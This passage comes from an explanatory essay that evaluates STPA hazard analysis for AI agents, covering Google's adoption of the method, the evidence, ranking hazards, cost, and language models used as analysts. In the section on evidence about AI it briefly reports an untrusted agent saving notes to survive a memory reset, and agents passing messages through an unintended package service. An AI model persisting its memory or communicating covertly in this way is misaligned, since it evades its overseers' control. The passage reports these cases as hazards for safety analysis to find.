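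In another case, Google's analysts drew a control structure with only four boxes and immediately noticed that one controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions. For comparison, Holthaus shows a data flow diagram with 33 boxes. Such diagrams don't distinguish commands from feedback, so missing feedback is easy to overlook.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains that Google's reliability engineers have adopted the whole STAMP framework, so the company evidently found the method useful. Continued use by a company that pays for its own outages is decent evidence, but it isn't independent, because the handbook's co-author worked on the pilot. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus were still teaching the method together in March 2026 (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*).

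### Evidence on AI

The evidence is thinner for AI. Rismani and colleagues' trial on three AI systems did not include a rival method for comparison. Johnson's and Kopeikin's studies of teamwork compared their results with earlier analyses, but each researcher was testing an extension he had invented.

In March 2025, Mylius sketched an analysis of an AI company whose own agent might send secret code to outsiders. One of the unsafe control actions he lists is that an untrusted agent saves notes in local files so that the information survives a memory reset. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared package service that nobody had designed for that purpose. The cases differ, but in both, one run can write to a place that a later or separate run can read. An analyst at OpenAI who had followed up Mylius's example might have asked about the package service.

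This is encouraging, but it is one example chosen after the event. Nobody has given two equally skilled teams the same AI agent, had one use STPA and the other a different method, and then observed what went wrong.

### Ranking hazards without probabilities

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, so a manager cannot tell from the analysis which repairs to make first. Its defenders usually reply that a false probability is worse than none. Participants in the FAA project saw an advantage in STPA's ability to assess new technology that lacks reliable failure rates.

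That reply works well for a new aircraft, which engineers cannot crash a thousand times as a test. It works less well for an AI agent, which developers can test many times. Suppose tests of the meeting assistant showed 2 leaks in every 1,000 emails and 1 wrongly moved event in every 100,000 edits. A service handling 5,000 of each a day would average ten leaks a day and one wrongly moved event every 20 days. The developer would fix the leaks first, unless wrongly moved events were far more serious.

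It seems sensible to find the scenarios with STPA and rank them with tests. The ranking would be unreliable for attacks, because an attacker will look for an input that the tests left out.

### Different analysts and unfinished lists

Two analysts may draw different control structures for the same system and find different hazards. Thomas and Van Houdt accept that success is limited without training, practice and an experienced facilitator, typically someone who has led large STPA projects for years. HAZOP also depends on its facilitator, but far more people have led a HAZOP, and an AI start-up may not know anyone qualified to lead an STPA.

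The analysis also has no obvious stopping point. The table of commands has a fixed number of cells, but each cell can contain many contexts, and each unsafe command can have many causes. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects that the number of system states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states (2²⁰). The output can be very long, as with the automated tool that proposed 5,138 requirements for a medical assistant.

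Defenders of STPA can argue that analysts don't need to examine every state. One safety constraint, such as restricting a system to a read-only copy of a database, can rule out a whole group of states. An analyst can reasonably stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new constraints, though the next scenario might have required one.

A company that can afford two separate teams could estimate how much both have missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. If the teams find a and b hazards, with c in common, the estimated total is

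N = a × b / c

If one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 46 different hazards, so about four remain to be found. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to miss the same hazards, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. It is still a better guide to the total than the length of either list.

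### Systems that change and agents that improvise

If a company added a tool to its agent every week, it would add about 21 during a five-month pilot like Google's, and the analysis would be out of date by the end. Small control structures help, because a four-box diagram takes much less time to update. Analysing the layer that all tool calls pass through also helps, because that layer changes less often than the tools. Neither approach helps if a new tool bypasses that layer.

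Harel's more fundamental objection is that STPA relies on engineers to identify most hazards during design, although AI components change their behaviour in use. In one of his examples, from Kandahar in 2001, someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit. The unit worked as designed, but it reset to a different mode from the one its users needed and replaced the target's coordinates with its own position.

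Harel proposes an extension in which software checks during operation that every part is working on the same scenario, and switches to a restricted, safe mode when it cannot confirm this. This suits agents quite well, because a program could compare what an agent is doing with the task its user gave it and pause the agent if they no longer match. But Harel acknowledges that the extension makes the analysis much more complex. A pause can also be dangerous, for example if the meeting assistant stops after moving a meeting but before telling anyone.

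Removing an agent's ability, such as access to live data, also prevents actions that no analyst listed. But STPA has no special method for handling an agent that needs an ability as broad as a command line.

### Cost and training

Reports differ on how much time and money STPA takes. The expert STPA team at the fertiliser plant took less time than the HAZOP team, while the students in Stuttgart took longer with STPA than with the older methods. Both results make sense if STPA takes a long time to learn but is fairly quick to use afterwards. Leveson says studies in other industries found it less expensive than standard techniques, particularly after training, but she wants proper cost comparisons with HAZOP.

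Holthaus acknowledges that the methods can be hard to learn. Google began with a class of 40 people in 2021. Examples such as the Mars Polar Lander did not convince software engineers, who could not see how they applied to their own work. A later workshop taught only control structures, but two days were not enough for participants to learn how much detail to include. The seven participants had each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to understand them all.

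Google then built a three-day workshop on the whole method. Registration filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own system. Google has since made short tutorials and started building a recorded course with homework, so that engineers begin an analysis as they learn. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, staff also discuss adapting the method to be more practical for commercial software.

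If Google has this much trouble, a small AI company will probably have more. It could hire a facilitator for its first analysis, but it would still need its own engineers to keep the analysis current.

### Language models as analysts

Much of an STPA is repetitive, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions (four per command) and 320 loss scenarios (four per unsafe action). They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, along with losses, hazards and examples from the STPA handbook. It drafted 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios, and people familiar with STPA graded them.

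The graders judged 39 of the unsafe actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies for comparison, in which about half or less of a model's output was correct.

The figure for scenarios is misleadingly high. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards. One was a satellite communication error that stops scientists from collecting data, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The graders marked all 22 as correct and useful. Without them, the count falls to 27 out of 50, close to the earlier results, although a few of the 22 may have concerned hazards that also apply to aircraft.

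The test also measured only whether the model's suggestions were good, not how many hazards it missed. The handbook is public, so the model may have seen the examples in training. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge this and call their study very small.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They asked the model which losses each hazard could lead to, for 75 pairs of hazards and losses in the handbook. The model found every link listed in the handbook and suggested nine more, including four in a radiation therapy example. One of those linked the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient", which seems to have been left out of the handbook by mistake. Language models may be better suited to checking a person's analysis for omissions than to writing it, since the person can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion.

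### Checking the assisting tool

An engineer who relies on a language model for hazard analysis adds another component that can cause harm. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that such a tool can cite a safety standard that does not exist or write a constraint too vague to test. Someone who tampers with the system description could also steer the analysis away from a hazard.

The paper's own tool uses ordinary software to create a space for each combination of a command and one of the four types of unsafe action. The model must fill each space or explain why that type does not apply, so it cannot skip any, though it can still give a poor answer.

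Models from five companies used this tool on three conventional systems, including an infusion pump and a car's emergency brake. With the same instructions and settings, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. These counts don't show which analysis was better. The longer lists might contain hazards that GPT-4o missed or many trivial variations, and no practising safety engineers had scored the lists.

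Giving the tool's model 21 specific instructions raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80% on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers wrote both the instructions and the grading rules, so an outside group might find a smaller improvement.

The researchers also had the tool analyse its own design. Two strong models together covered all eight of the researchers' principles for governing such tools, while a weaker pair covered three. But the prompt already contained the principles, and a program counted a principle as covered when certain words appeared. The weaker pair's score rose to six when the researchers removed the principles from the prompt, so the score is not a good test of whether the tool can analyse its own hazards.

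If a second model checked the first, its own reliability would also be in question, particularly if the two tend to miss the same things. A company could instead test the model on old designs whose flaws its engineers already know, leaving those flaws out of the description and counting how many the model finds. The designs would have to be private, so that the model could not have read about their flaws in training. The test would cover only the kinds of hazard the engineers had met before, so a qualified person would still have to review the model's work on a new system.
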